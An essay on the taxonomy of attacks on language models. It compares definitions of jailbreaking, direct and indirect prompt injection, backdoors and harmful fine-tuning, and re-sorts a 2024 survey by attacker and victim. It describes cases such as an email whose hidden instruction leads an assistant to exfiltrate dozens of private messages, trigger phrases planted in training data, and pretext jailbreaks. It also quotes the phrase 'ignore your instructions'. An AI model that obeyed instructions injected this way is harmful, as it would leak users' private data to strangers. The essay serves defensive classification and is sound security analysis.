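# Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors in surveys of attacks on language models: telling them apart and matching defenses to each

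## Three attacks on language models: who attacks and who is harmed

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models and sell access to them, and other companies build them into products such as chatbots, coding tools and assistants that read a person's mail. Researchers publish surveys that sort the many known attacks on these products, and three kinds come up often. A *jailbreak* is input with which a user gets a model to produce what its safety training or its provider's policy forbids. *Prompt injection* is untrusted text that an application combines with trusted instructions and that the model then follows as an instruction. A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that somebody puts into a model, usually by tampering with its training data (*data poisoning*), and that appears only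 when a particular word, phrase or condition (the *trigger*) is present.

Jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors all make a model do something it should not, so they are easy to confuse. They differ in who attacks whom, and an email assistant is a useful example. A software company, the developer, pays for access to a commercial model from the provider that trained it, and connects the model to its customers' mailboxes. The assistant can search messages, summarize them and send replies. A model that can act through tools like this is called an *agent*.

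### Where outside text gets in

The provider makes the model in stages, which *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) describes. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the web. A model with only this training is a poor assistant. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it does not follow requests because web text holds few instructions with their answers, and that it reproduces the bias and toxicity of its sources. The provider therefore trains it further on instructions paired with good answers, and then on people's judgments of which replies are better. This later training also teaches the model to refuse certain requests, but refusing is a learned tendency that the right wording can sometimes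 get around.

Then the developer writes a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that explain what the assistant is for and how it should use its tools. When a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the application joins the system prompt, the user's request and the text of the emails into one sequence and gives it to the model. Special markers show where one message stops and the next begins, but the model has only learned to give them weight. In *Prompt injection* (2023), the software developer and blogger Simon Willison showed how weak this learned distinction can be. He used GPT-4's system prompt to make the model translate into French, then typed a user message that imitated a new system instruction, and the model answered in pirate English.

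An attacker can therefore reach the assistant through its training data, the user's own messages, or the documents it reads. The table groups the attacks by these routes and adds a fourth case, *harmful fine-tuning*, in which a customer retrains a model and removes its safeguards.

| Attack | Attacker | Victim | Entry point | Moment | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The assistant's own user | Hard to name | The user's messages | Use | The provider's policy on what the model may produce |
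| Prompt injection | A stranger who sends an email | The user whose mail leaks | The text of the email | Use | Only the user and the developer may instruct the assistant |
| Backdoor | Someone who can alter training data | The user, and the companies that trusted the model | The training data | Training, with the harm at use | Only the trainer decides what the model learns |
| Harmful fine-tuning | A customer with access to further training | Hard to name | The customer's own training examples | Training, after the provider has finished | The provider's policy |

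### The jailbreak and its missing victim

Suppose a user wants an assistant to write a phishing email that pretends to come from a bank, which the provider's policy forbids. The assistant refuses a plain request, so the user tries a pretext. Carlini and colleagues recall that people got around early ChatGPT's safeguards by posing as researchers who studied the harms of language models and needed test cases of what a model should never say. Carlini and colleagues also point out that the user doesn't need stealth, because the person reading the reply also wrote the attack.

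It is harder to say whom a jailbreak harms, because the user gets what they wanted. But the user has broken one of the provider's rules, and the provider can certainly be harmed as a result. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, his collected posts on the subject, calls the most common case a "screenshot attack", in which somebody tricks a model into an embarrassing reply and publishes a screenshot of it. The harm can go well beyond embarrassment. On 15 June 2026, Willison (2026) discussed a jailbreak of an Anthropic model that had triggered a response from the US government, although the company classed it as only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak".

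The people with the most to lose from a jailbreak are usually outside the conversation. Someone who receives a phishing email written by a jailbroken model, for example, is harmed only if the user sends it and the recipient falls for it. In *Beware EviLLM*, a study of attacks on AI coding tools, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) observe that the attacker and the target of a jailbreak are often the same user, which makes the consequences for anyone else less direct and sometimes harder to evaluate.

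It is unclear how much harm reaches those people. In March 2024 Willison did not think he had heard of a real crime that a jailbreak had made possible, and he noted that determined criminals have plenty of other sources. His first point now looks doubtful, because Ryu and colleagues describe an underground trade in chatbots that produce malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites for criminals. Some sellers run their own models, and others pass jailbreak prompts to public ones. His second point still stands, because the existence of a market does not show how much its customers would have managed without it.

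The missing victim also limits what a test of jailbreaks can measure. Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a success when $\text{isToxic}(\text{Gen}(X))$ is true, where $X$ is the attacker's input, $\text{Gen}(X)$ is the model's reply, and isToxic checks whether the reply contains a chosen toxic word. They call this definition extremely simplistic and chose toxicity because a program can check for it, which is reasonable in a study of the limits of safety training. But a toxic word that only the attacker sees harms nobody. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, therefore measures how often a rule failed here, not how much harm resulted.

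SnailSploit's *Jailbreaking* (2025), an entry in a security wiki, traces the word "jailbreak" to phones, which owners jailbreak to escape the maker's restrictions. The comparison fits fairly well on the question of who is harmed, because someone who jailbreaks their own phone wrongs the manufacturer, if anyone. The methods are less alike, since phone jailbreakers exploit a software flaw, whereas users of a language model mostly use persuasive prompts.

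### The stranger's email

In this example of prompt injection, the user is honest and asks the assistant only to summarize new mail. One message, written by a stranger, contains an instruction for the assistant to find certain private emails and forward them to an outside address. The application puts this text into the same sequence as the user's request. If the model obeys, the stranger receives the user's private emails, and the user may never notice.

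The victim here is the user. Forwarding mail is an ordinary task that the user might well ask for, so no policy on forbidden content applies. The problem is that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. Carlini and colleagues draw the same distinction between a malicious user and an honest user whose assistant processes a malicious third party's data. They add that the third party may face stricter constraints. An email meant to steal from its reader, for example, has to look harmless or hide its instruction.

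Security testers have shown that prompt injection works in real email products. Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *stealing emails via prompt injections*, examined an email client that adds a ChatGPT-like assistant to a Google Mail account. They found that an attacker can hide an instruction in an email's formatting code and the model will still interpret it, even if the user does not directly interact with the email. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, reports a case in Superhuman, a commercial product. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an instruction injected in one email led the assistant to submit content from dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, to a form the attacker controlled. The assistant did not need permission to send mail, because Superhuman let its pages load images from a Google address, and Google Forms at that address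 would store any data in the image request. The company has since issued a fix.

The harm depends on what the application can reach. Willison has noted that nobody is hurt when a translation program answers in the wrong style and shows the answer only to the person who tricked it. This is *direct* prompt injection, in which the attacker types into the application, and like a jailbreak it can have no victim. The stranger's email is *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker's text is in something the model reads. Willison credits that term to Kai Greshake and his team, who hid instructions in a web page that made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to extract a reader's name.

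The rule about who may instruct the model can also fail by accident, without an attacker. Somebody built a demonstration chatbot on the documentation of Willison's software and asked it for the meaning of life. It answered in the character of a gerbil, because the search had turned up release notes with a sample prompt for exactly that.

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, instead followed contrary instructions inside it. Willison compared this to SQL injection, an old flaw in programs that query databases. If a program pastes a username into a database command, an attacker can enter a "username" that contains another command, perhaps one that deletes a table. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and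 the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the model designs of the time.

Willison claims to have named prompt injection, not to have discovered it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), published ten days after his post, reports that the company privately disclosed the flaw on 3 May of that year. This is the company's own account of having found the flaw first, though nothing in Willison's version contradicts it.

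### Attacks during training

In a backdoor attack, someone who wants phishing emails to get past an assistant's warnings might add examples to the data that the provider uses to train the model or that the developer uses to fine-tune it. Each example pairs a particular harmless phrase with a label saying the message is safe. The assistant passes its tests because no tester knows the phrase. Months later, the attacker sends a phishing email containing the phrase, and the assistant tells the user that the email is safe. The user loses money, and the provider and developer have sold a product with behavior that neither intended.

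Verma and colleagues rank attacks by the access they need. Anyone can type into an application, but an attack on training requires access to some of the data and perhaps to the training procedure too. They expect attacks on training mostly from insiders or state-level actors. That seems right for the private data a company uses to tune a model, but less so for pre-training, where much of the text comes from the web and strangers can write what they like. Verma and colleagues themselves list the collection of web-scale data as a possible entry point, along with the people who label examples by hand.

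*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used the terms "backdoor" and "trigger" for image classifiers, before today's chatbots existed. In its setting, a user pays someone else to train a network $F$. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they accept the network only if its accuracy on data they kept back reaches a target, $\mathcal{A}(F, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$. A malicious trainer wants the network to pass this test but also to give every input $x$ with a secret property, $\mathcal{P}(x) = 1$, a different label from the one an honestly trained network would give. These aims hardly conflict, because the held-back data almost never contains inputs with that property.

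Gu and colleagues built a backdoored network to recognize American road signs. It read a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit, yet its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. They then retrained a backdoored network to recognize Swedish signs, and the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. That should worry an email company that buys a model and tunes it to its own needs. These figures come from small image networks whose whole training process the attacker ran, so they do not carry over to a language model with a small share of poisoned training data, but accuracy tests on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor there too.

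Harmful fine-tuning also happens during training, but the attacker is the one who trains the model. Some providers let customers *fine-tune* a model, meaning train it further on their own examples, and others release the model outright. A customer who wants phishing emails on demand can train away the model's refusals by supplying examples of compliance. The result resembles a jailbreak that doesn't have to be repeated, and, as in a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and not the victim. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) points out that existing safeguards restrict what a model does in use but do not cover customers who can change the model itself. It also reports that well-meant training data weakens a model's safety training, though less than harmful data does. The email developer might tune its assistant on old customer correspondence to get the company's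 tone right, and end up with one that refuses less than the model it bought.

Gu and colleagues mention in a footnote another attack on stop signs, in which different researchers designed patterned stickers that make an honestly trained network misread the sign. In both attacks, a driver would see much the same thing, a stop sign with something stuck to it and a car that does not stop. But the patterned stickers exploit an accidental weakness, while a backdoor sticker triggers behavior that the trainer planted. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain a threat even if somebody found a cure for the accidental weakness, since neural networks are supposed to react to special features of their input.

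With the email assistant, too, different attacks can cause the same failure. If it vouches for a fraudulent message, someone may have put an instruction in that message or planted a phrase in the training data a year earlier. If it writes a phishing email, its user may have found a pretext that worked, or a customer may have retrained the model. A survey that puts all these cases under one heading sorts attacks by what the model did wrong and leaves out who attacked and who was harmed.

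## Choosing a definition: rival ways to draw the lines

Two people can agree on who attacked the email assistant and who was harmed, yet disagree on what to call the attack. Some writers define an attack by what the attacker wanted the model to produce, and others by how the attacker's text overrode someone's instructions. Many attacks fit both definitions, so the name depends on which one the writer applies first.

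Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present their own scheme, PIAtlas, in *SoK* and count more than a dozen earlier taxonomies of injection and jailbreaking, which classify attacks by criteria such as the attacker's knowledge of the model, the route of delivery or the kind of damage. They also surveyed more than twenty public datasets of injection attacks and found no standard set of categories in any of them.

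### Willison's rule

Willison (2024) published "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing" on 5 March 2024 because he kept seeing people call jailbreaking "prompt injection". The personal blog maxime.sh reproduces his wording in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Willison defines prompt injection as a class of attacks on applications built on language models that work by concatenating (joining end to end) untrusted input with a trusted prompt written by the developer. He defines jailbreaking as a class of attacks that try to subvert the safety filters inside the models themselves. He adds that an attack is not prompt injection if it doesn't involve joining trusted and untrusted text.

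The rule follows from his comparison with SQL injection, where the mistake was the joining, so an attack that involves no joining is not prompt injection. The rule is also practical because developers can check it by reading their own code, without guessing at anyone's motives.

This test works better for excluding attacks than for including them, though. A consumer chatbot usually has its own system prompt, so a user who talks it into writing a phishing email has also put untrusted text next to trusted text. If that were enough, nearly every jailbreak of a commercial chatbot would count as an injection, which Willison clearly doesn't intend. The other half of his distinction, whether the attack overrode the developer's instructions or the model's safety training, has to settle these cases. That is harder to determine from the code, and one message can override both.

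### Jailbreaking as a kind of injection

Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a competition in attacking language models. His post *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (Schulhoff, 2024) is dated 4 February, a month before Willison's. In it he writes that he had always taken injection to mean tricking a model into doing something bad, and jailbreaking to mean tricking it, usually in a chatbot, into breaking a company's terms of service. Under these definitions, every jailbreak is an injection.

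Schulhoff changed his mind after a discussion on X, which he describes in a later version, Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024). Riley Goodside had shown an injection attack that used invisible text, and a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Prompter questioned whether it was an injection. Willison replied with his distinction, and Kai Greshake drew a diagram of it. When Schulhoff wrote the HackAPrompt paper, he could find no clear, agreed definitions, so he used what he took to be the community's consensus. A survey that cites that paper for its definitions is citing a view he has since dropped.

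His revised definitions are close to Willison's. Injection overrides the developer's instructions with untrusted user input, and jailbreaking gets past a model's safety mechanisms. But he also describes jailbreaking as something done to a model "without any developer instructions", which is much narrower. Read strictly, this would mean that nobody can jailbreak a product that has a system prompt. He probably doesn't intend that, since his own example of a jailbreak is a persona prompt for ChatGPT.

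His example of injection is awkward too, because by his definitions it is also a jailbreak. A website pastes each visitor's description of themselves into a prompt that asks for a book recommendation, and one visitor enters an instruction to threaten the president. The instruction overrides the developer's, but it also asks for something that a model's safety training would normally make it refuse.

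The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, still holds the view that Schulhoff gave up. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the first entry in its 2025 list for language model applications, defines the vulnerability as user prompts changing a model's behavior or output in unintended ways. It treats jailbreaking as the form of injection in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely.

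This definition doesn't require an attacker or that texts be joined. In one of OWASP's nine example scenarios, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written with AI. An applicant unaware of the instruction asks a model to improve their résumé and sets off the detection. That counts as an injection, and so would the documentation chatbot that answered as a gerbil. In another scenario, an attacker gets past a model's safety measures by appending a seemingly meaningless string of characters to a prompt. Willison would call this a jailbreak.

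In the same entry, OWASP acknowledges that the two attacks need different safeguards. It says developers can protect an application against injection through its system prompt and input handling, but preventing jailbreaks takes continuing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. A company that builds on somebody else's model cannot make those updates. Yet none of the seven measures OWASP recommends is further training. Filtering inputs and outputs should help against both attacks. Restricting the model's access, marking external content and asking a person to approve risky actions are good advice for an email assistant, but they do little to stop a user who asks a chatbot for a phishing email and then sends it himself.

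OWASP (2026) replaced the 2025 list with a new edition on 3 August 2026, and prompt injection is still first, as LLM01. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells security testing for AI agents, paraphrases the new definition as input that changes the model's behavior in ways the application developer did not intend. The 2025 entry did not specify whose intentions counted. In Respan's account, jailbreaking is also now a subset of *direct* injection, which comes from the user or someone with the user's access. Indirect injection comes from outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw.

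### NIST's two editions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference work on attacks against machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a January 2024 post named after that work, Willison noted that the edition of the time had separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection. He called its placement of jailbreaking in the direct section a misclassification.

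The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), calls one section "Direct Prompting Attacks and Mitigations" and the next "Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks and Mitigations". The first title addresses part of Willison's complaint, because someone who jailbreaks a model with no system prompt has prompted it directly, whether or not they have injected anything.

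The index of attacks is another matter. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI there by what the attack violates, in five groups:

- availability violations: data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, prompt injection
- integrity violations: the same three, plus backdoor poisoning, targeted poisoning and misaligned outputs
- privacy compromises: both kinds of injection again, backdoor poisoning, prompt extraction, the compromise of connected resources, and several ways of extracting data
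- misuse violations: prompt injection
- supply chain attacks: model poisoning

Neither the index nor the table of contents has an entry called jailbreaking. A user who gets a model to write a phishing email has presumably committed a misuse violation, and the only attack in that group is prompt injection. A reader who starts from the index will therefore still classify jailbreaking as prompt injection, although the section heading no longer does. Indirect prompt injection appears in the first three groups but not under misuse.

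### Definitions that can overlap

Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, as an attack on the model's safety training to get content the model was trained to refuse. They define injection by how it works. The attacker's text joins the instructions of an application or a user and overrides them, because the model does not reliably separate instructions from other input. Under these definitions, neither category contains the other, and an attack can be either one or both.

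They make this precise by writing the model's input as $C = \langle s, u, d \rangle$, where $s$ is the system prompt, $u$ the user's message, and $d$ the data, such as web pages, documents and tool results. The attacker puts text $x$ into $u$ in direct injection and into one of the pieces of $d$ in indirect injection. Either way, the attack succeeds when the response violates the policy in $s$ or the original intent of $u$.

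Under this definition, a direct attack can only violate the honest intent in $s$, because the attacker wrote $u$. If there is no system prompt, there can be no direct injection, however the attacker phrases the message. An indirect attack is still possible when $s$ is empty, because it can override an honest user's request. Damianakis and Psounis accordingly leave jailbreak benchmarks out of their collection of attacks, since those are lists of harmful requests with no system instructions to break.

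The definition also affects what a test has to measure. The attacker looks for the text that does best on

$$\sup_{x \in V^k} \Pr[\text{JUDGE}(R, O) = \text{True}],$$

where $V^k$ is every possible text of $k$ tokens (the word-pieces a model reads), $R$ is the model's response, $O$ is the attacker's objective, and JUDGE checks whether the response achieves $O$ in violation of the policy in force. The toxicity check that Carlini and colleagues used for jailbreaks needed only the reply. This one needs the application's rules as well, so nobody can compute a success rate for direct injection on a bare model.

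Damianakis and Psounis rank the channels a model reads by authority. The trainer's hard rules come first, then the provider's and developer's prompts, then the user, and last web pages and uploaded files, which have no authority. They write that injection breaks this order below the top tier, while jailbreaks target the top tier. This makes the two attacks sound mutually exclusive, although a page earlier the paper treats them as overlapping. The sensible reading is that one text can break both a rule at the top and another lower down.

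### Six test cases

The differences are easier to see on particular attacks:

1. A user gets a phishing email out of a model with no system prompt by inventing a pretext.
2. A user makes a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor, against the shop's instructions.
3. A user gets a chatbot to reveal its confidential system prompt.
4. A web page tells an agent to send its user's private files to a stranger.
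5. A user asks for a summary of a web page, and text in the page makes the model show them content that the provider forbids.
6. A user who wants a phishing email writes the request into a document of their own and uploads it to a document assistant.

The last two attacks use the same kind of channel to get the same kind of content, but differ in who wrote the text. Damianakis and Psounis classify the first three kinds of attack themselves. The other classifications come from applying each definition's wording. The Schulhoff column uses his revised view.

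| Case | Willison | Schulhoff | OWASP | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Damianakis and Psounis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forbidden request, bare model | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, so also direct injection | Direct prompting attack, under misuse | Jailbreak |
| 2. Shop chatbot's rules | Injection | Injection | Direct injection | Direct prompting attack, under integrity | Direct injection |
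| 3. System prompt revealed | Injection | Injection | Direct injection, with a separate entry for leaked prompts | Prompt extraction, under privacy | Direct injection |
| 4. Web page commands agent | Injection | Injection | Indirect injection | Indirect prompt injection, under privacy | Indirect injection |
| 5. Web page shows forbidden content | Both | Both | 2025: both. 2026: indirect injection only | Indirect prompt injection, under integrity | Both |
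| 6. User's own document | Jailbreak, and injection if it overrides the developer | Jailbreak, and injection if it overrides the developer | 2025: jailbreak and indirect injection. 2026: jailbreak and direct injection | The index leaves it open | Jailbreak, and injection if the system prompt rules it out |

Schulhoff's original view would make all six cases injections, as OWASP's 2025 definition does.

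Case 1 shows most clearly whether a writer treats jailbreaking as a kind of injection. There is no real disagreement about Cases 2 and 4, although Schulhoff's revised definition mentions only user input and has to be read loosely to cover the web page in Case 4. OWASP draws an additional boundary in Case 4. According to Respan, a risk moves to a separate OWASP list for agentic applications once the model can act through tools and carry memory between sessions, and OWASP advises people to read both lists.

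In case 3, the answer depends on what the developer wrote. If the system prompt tells the model to keep its instructions private, the user has overridden a rule. If it does not, and the user simply asks, there seems to be nothing for an injection to override. NIST's index and OWASP's separate entry, which the 2026 list renames Hidden Context Exposure, avoid this problem because they classify by what leaked. Respan reports OWASP's position that nobody should treat a system prompt as a secret, which makes a leak less serious than it may seem.

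Case 5 deserves the most attention in a survey. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, notes in its glossary that content planted by an attacker can use the framing of a jailbreak, as it does here. The user is innocent and may be upset by the output. If a survey defines a jailbreak as something a *user* does, this attack is only an injection. If it defines a jailbreak by the forbidden content, the attack is both. Either definition is defensible, but a provider that suspends accounts for jailbreaking should not rely on the second alone, because it would punish the victim of the attack.

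Most of these schemes distinguish direct from indirect injection, but they disagree about the uploaded file in Case 6. OWASP's 2025 entry counts injections from outside sources "such as websites or files" as indirect, which includes the upload. The 2026 version, as Respan describes it, reserves that term for content the user did not write, so the same upload becomes direct. Damianakis and Psounis classify it both ways. Their formal definition depends on where the text sits, which makes the injection indirect, while their threat model depends on who the attacker is, which makes it direct. This inconsistency has little effect on their scheme because they record placement only as a side note.

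For a survey with a column for direct and indirect, going by who wrote the text seems better, because the word "indirect" is useful mainly as a warning that someone other than the user is giving instructions. The surveyor also has to check whose assistant reads the document. In another of OWASP's scenarios, an applicant uploads a résumé with hidden instructions, and the employer's model recommends the applicant. The applicant wrote the document, but the employer runs the model and makes the bad hire, so this is much closer to the stranger's email than to case 6.

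### Which definition suits which work

For product security, the definitions from Willison and from Damianakis and Psounis are the most useful because they point developers to the places where an application mixes its instructions with text from elsewhere. They don't cover what a model on its own will produce, so a chatbot could pass every injection test and still write phishing emails for anyone who gives it a convincing pretext.

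People who write safety policy, by contrast, care whether the model produced forbidden content, so a definition of jailbreaking by its goal suits them. That definition covers cases 1, 5 and 6, however the attack was delivered, but misses cases 2 and 3 entirely. A shop chatbot that praises a competitor does not violate a provider's policy.

The cause of an incident is often unknown when it is first reported. Someone may notice that private files have gone to a stranger before anyone finds the web page responsible. NIST's index suits this stage because it starts from what went wrong, and OWASP's broad definition lets people report an incident without deciding whether there was an attacker. Both cause problems when incidents are counted. For example, prompt injection appears in four of NIST's five groups, so one incident that leaks data and also corrupts an answer can be counted twice.

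Prompt injection's place in OWASP's 2026 top ten depended on how the evidence was weighted. OWASP (2026) announced that it had tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. According to Respan, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, classified the 6,639 that had enough detail, and gave them a quarter of the weight, with a vote of practitioners making up the rest. On the raw counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten, but the vote kept it first.

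The project's leaders think the low count reflects how hard companies work to stop injections, which leaves fewer successes to report. That may well be right, but the categories could also explain part of it. If an email assistant obeys a stranger and forwards private messages, someone classifying the incident could choose Prompt Injection, Sensitive Information Disclosure, or Excessive Agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more power than it needs. If most people classify by the damage, injections will look rare even if they are common. Incident reports can avoid this by recording the cause and the damage separately. They should also name the OWASP edition, because LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and now means Unbounded Consumption.

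OWASP's treatment of training attacks has a similar weakness. Respan reports that the 2026 entry on data and model poisoning now includes tuning a model to remove its safety behavior. The entry therefore covers both a customer who removes safeguards from a model they are using and a stranger who plants a backdoor in a model that other people will trust. Both act at the training stage, but a defense against one may do nothing against the other.

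The overlapping definitions are the best starting point for a survey. With them, an author can mark case 5 as both attacks and keep the bare-model jailbreak out of the injection column. The definitions don't cover who the victim is, so the author has to record that separately.

### The case for an umbrella term

Schulhoff gave up his old definition but kept a term for the whole family of attacks, which is useful to have. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a large survey of prompting techniques, uses "prompt hacking" in its security chapter, with subsections on types, risks and hardening measures.

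Jailbreaking and injection can lead to the same harms, as Learn Prompting points out, and someone looking at a strange reply in a log may not be able to tell which one produced it. Damianakis and Psounis kept several techniques from jailbreak research in their taxonomy, including personas, refusal suppression and strings of meaningless characters, because attackers also use them in injections. Both attacks may even exploit the same weakness in how models tell who is speaking, which Willison has discussed as "role confusion". Anyone who collects attack texts or trains people to test models would waste effort by treating the two separately.

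Pillar Security's *The Terminology Problem Causing Security Teams Real Risks*, a security vendor's blog post, grants that a single category for jailbreaks and prompt injection has some logic, since both manipulate a model through crafted input and one heading makes a simpler taxonomy. But it objects that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying whether the product covers jailbreaks, direct injection or indirect injection, so a company may buy protection against the wrong attack.

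That objection is more to using one term for two things than to umbrella terms in general. When OWASP calls the whole family "prompt injection", readers can't tell whether a writer means the family or the particular attack on an application. Pillar Security reports that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attack techniques against AI systems, also classes jailbreaking as a form of injection. But OWASP's own cross-references to that catalog list a separate code for jailbreaks, alongside those for direct and indirect injection, so people can distinguish the two even within a shared entry. "Prompt hacking" avoids the ambiguity, and so does NIST's "direct prompting attacks" for the part of the family that a user types in.

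The term "prompt hacking" does not justify a single list of defenses, because OWASP itself acknowledges that preventing jailbreaks requires changes to the model that most developers cannot make. The term is also vague, because a backdoor's trigger often arrives in a prompt. A loose reading could therefore include backdoors, although the attacker plants them during training.

An umbrella term helps a survey most in the search for papers. Schulhoff and colleagues complain of conflicting vocabulary throughout the literature on prompting, and they searched three databases with 44 keywords to collect their papers. Someone who searches only for "prompt injection" will miss relevant papers that call the attack jailbreaking, and will find many jailbreaks labeled as injections. Searching under the broad term and then labeling each paper by what its attacker did takes longer, but it keeps the survey's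 coverage from depending on which term each paper uses.

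## Re-sorting one survey by attacker and victim

Labeling each paper by what its attacker did is easier with a fixed form. For every attack paper that a survey cites, the reader fills in six fields and only afterwards looks at the survey's label:

1. Attacker: who wrote the hostile text or altered the data, and whether that person is also the application's user.
2. Access: what the attacker must be able to do, such as type into a chat window, publish a web page, read the model's internal numbers or change its training data.
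3. Victim: who loses something.
4. Entry point: where the hostile material gets in.
5. Stage: training or use.
6. Goal: what has to happen before the researchers count the attack as a success.

The victim field causes the most trouble, partly because machine learning researchers often call the attacked model the "victim model". A model can't lose money or private mail, so the field should name a person or a company. For many jailbreak papers, the correct entry is "none named".

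An attack's entry point doesn't always identify the attacker, so the two are best kept separate. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection, describes a website that slips a malicious instruction into text that visitors copy. When a visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, the instruction arrives in the user's own message, as a jailbreak would. But the attacker is whoever runs the website, and the user is the victim.

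The form has no field for technique because the same phrase, such as "ignore your instructions", can appear in a jailbreak, a direct injection or a stranger's email. Damianakis and Psounis also separate technique from delivery channel and goal. Their scheme covers how attackers construct the text, so when they map older categories onto it, they leave out indirect injection, which they treat as a delivery channel, and prompt leaking, which they treat as a goal.

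Many papers leave a field unstated. The reader should check the threat model if there is one, then the method for what the researchers had to do to make the attack work, then the tests. If the answer isn't there, the entry is "not stated", with any guess beside it and marked as such. The reader shouldn't fill the gap from the survey's label, because the exercise is testing that label. The reader can try each plausible answer instead. If they all lead to the same label, the gap doesn't matter for sorting, though it may matter later for choosing a defense.

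The record then determines the label: jailbreak, direct or indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, backdoor or harmful fine-tuning. A paper with no attacker is not an attack paper and should be removed from the table.

### A survey from March 2024

*Breaking Down the Defenses* (Chowdhury, Islam and colleagues, March 2024) sorts attacks on language models into jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. No later version of the survey seems to have replaced it.

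Verma and colleagues list the survey by Chowdhury and colleagues among those that organize attacks by technique, and object that such schemes "lack the description of a corresponding threat model". This is slightly unfair, because the summary table at the end of the survey has three columns under the heading "Threat Model", for white-box, gray-box and black-box attacks, which differ in how much the attacker knows about the model's internals. The table therefore covers part of one field, access, but has no column for who attacks or who is harmed.

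Sorting attacks by access alone, as Verma and colleagues do, would not have solved the problem. They put everything an attacker can do through an application's input into one group called "jailbreak attacks", so a user who steals a shop chatbot's instructions is grouped with a user who wants a phishing email.

Chowdhury and colleagues also had no settled vocabulary to follow. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, had defined jailbreaking as getting a model "to do or say unintended things through prompting", which also covers nearly every injection. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, used "prompt injections" for users' attempts to misuse chatbots. Willison's post insisting on the distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection came out in the same month as the survey. The fairest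 test is therefore to compare each of the survey's labels with what the cited researchers did and what they called it.

### The prompt injection entries

Chowdhury and colleagues discuss nine papers under prompt injection, seven of which are in their summary table. Greshake and colleagues' paper, which the survey cites as Abdelnabi et al. after the author order of a later version, clearly belongs under prompt injection. The attacker is a third party, the victims are other people who use the application, and the goals include stealing their data and spreading the injected instruction to more users.

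*Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) also belongs under injection, but its attacker is the application's own user, who can reach only the public interface. The paper's method, HouYi, succeeded against 31 of the 36 commercial services tested. The victims are the companies that run the services, because the attacker can copy their hidden prompts or use the models they pay for.

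Liu and colleagues expressly exclude attackers who plant text in outside sources, which are the attackers Greshake and colleagues study. The 86.1% therefore doesn't show how often an attack in a stranger's email would succeed. Someone relying on the survey couldn't know this, because Chowdhury and colleagues report the figure without saying who the attacker is. They also describe Greshake and colleagues' attack as able to fully compromise a model, without mentioning that the attacker is someone other than the user.

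The HouYi paper also helps with the goal field. In a pilot on ten services, Liu and colleagues got two chatbots to answer an injected question about the capital of the USA, but did not count this as a convincing success because chatbots are meant to answer questions.

The survey lists Perez and Ribeiro (2022), *Ignore Previous Prompt*, twice, once as an injection and once as a jailbreak. They took 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page and put hostile text where the user's input goes. In *goal hijacking*, the attacker tries to make the model print a chosen phrase instead of doing its job. In *prompt leaking*, the attacker tries to make it reveal the application's prompt. Success rates reached 58.6% for hijacking in the main comparison and 23.6% for leaking. The attacker is a malicious user and the victim is presumably the developer, so both attacks are direct injection. *Survey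 of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) classifies them that way.

In the jailbreak section, Chowdhury and colleagues write that Perez and Ribeiro override a model's "programmed ethical constraints". The results don't fit that description very well, because the attack worked best when the phrase it tried to make the model print was harmless. It succeeded 70.0% of the time with a harmless phrase, 58.6% with "I hate humans" and 49.3% with "Kill all humans". The lower rates do suggest that the model was somewhat reluctant to print hostile phrases, so in those runs the attacker may also have had to overcome a little safety training. That might justify a note beside the injection entry, but hardly a second entry.

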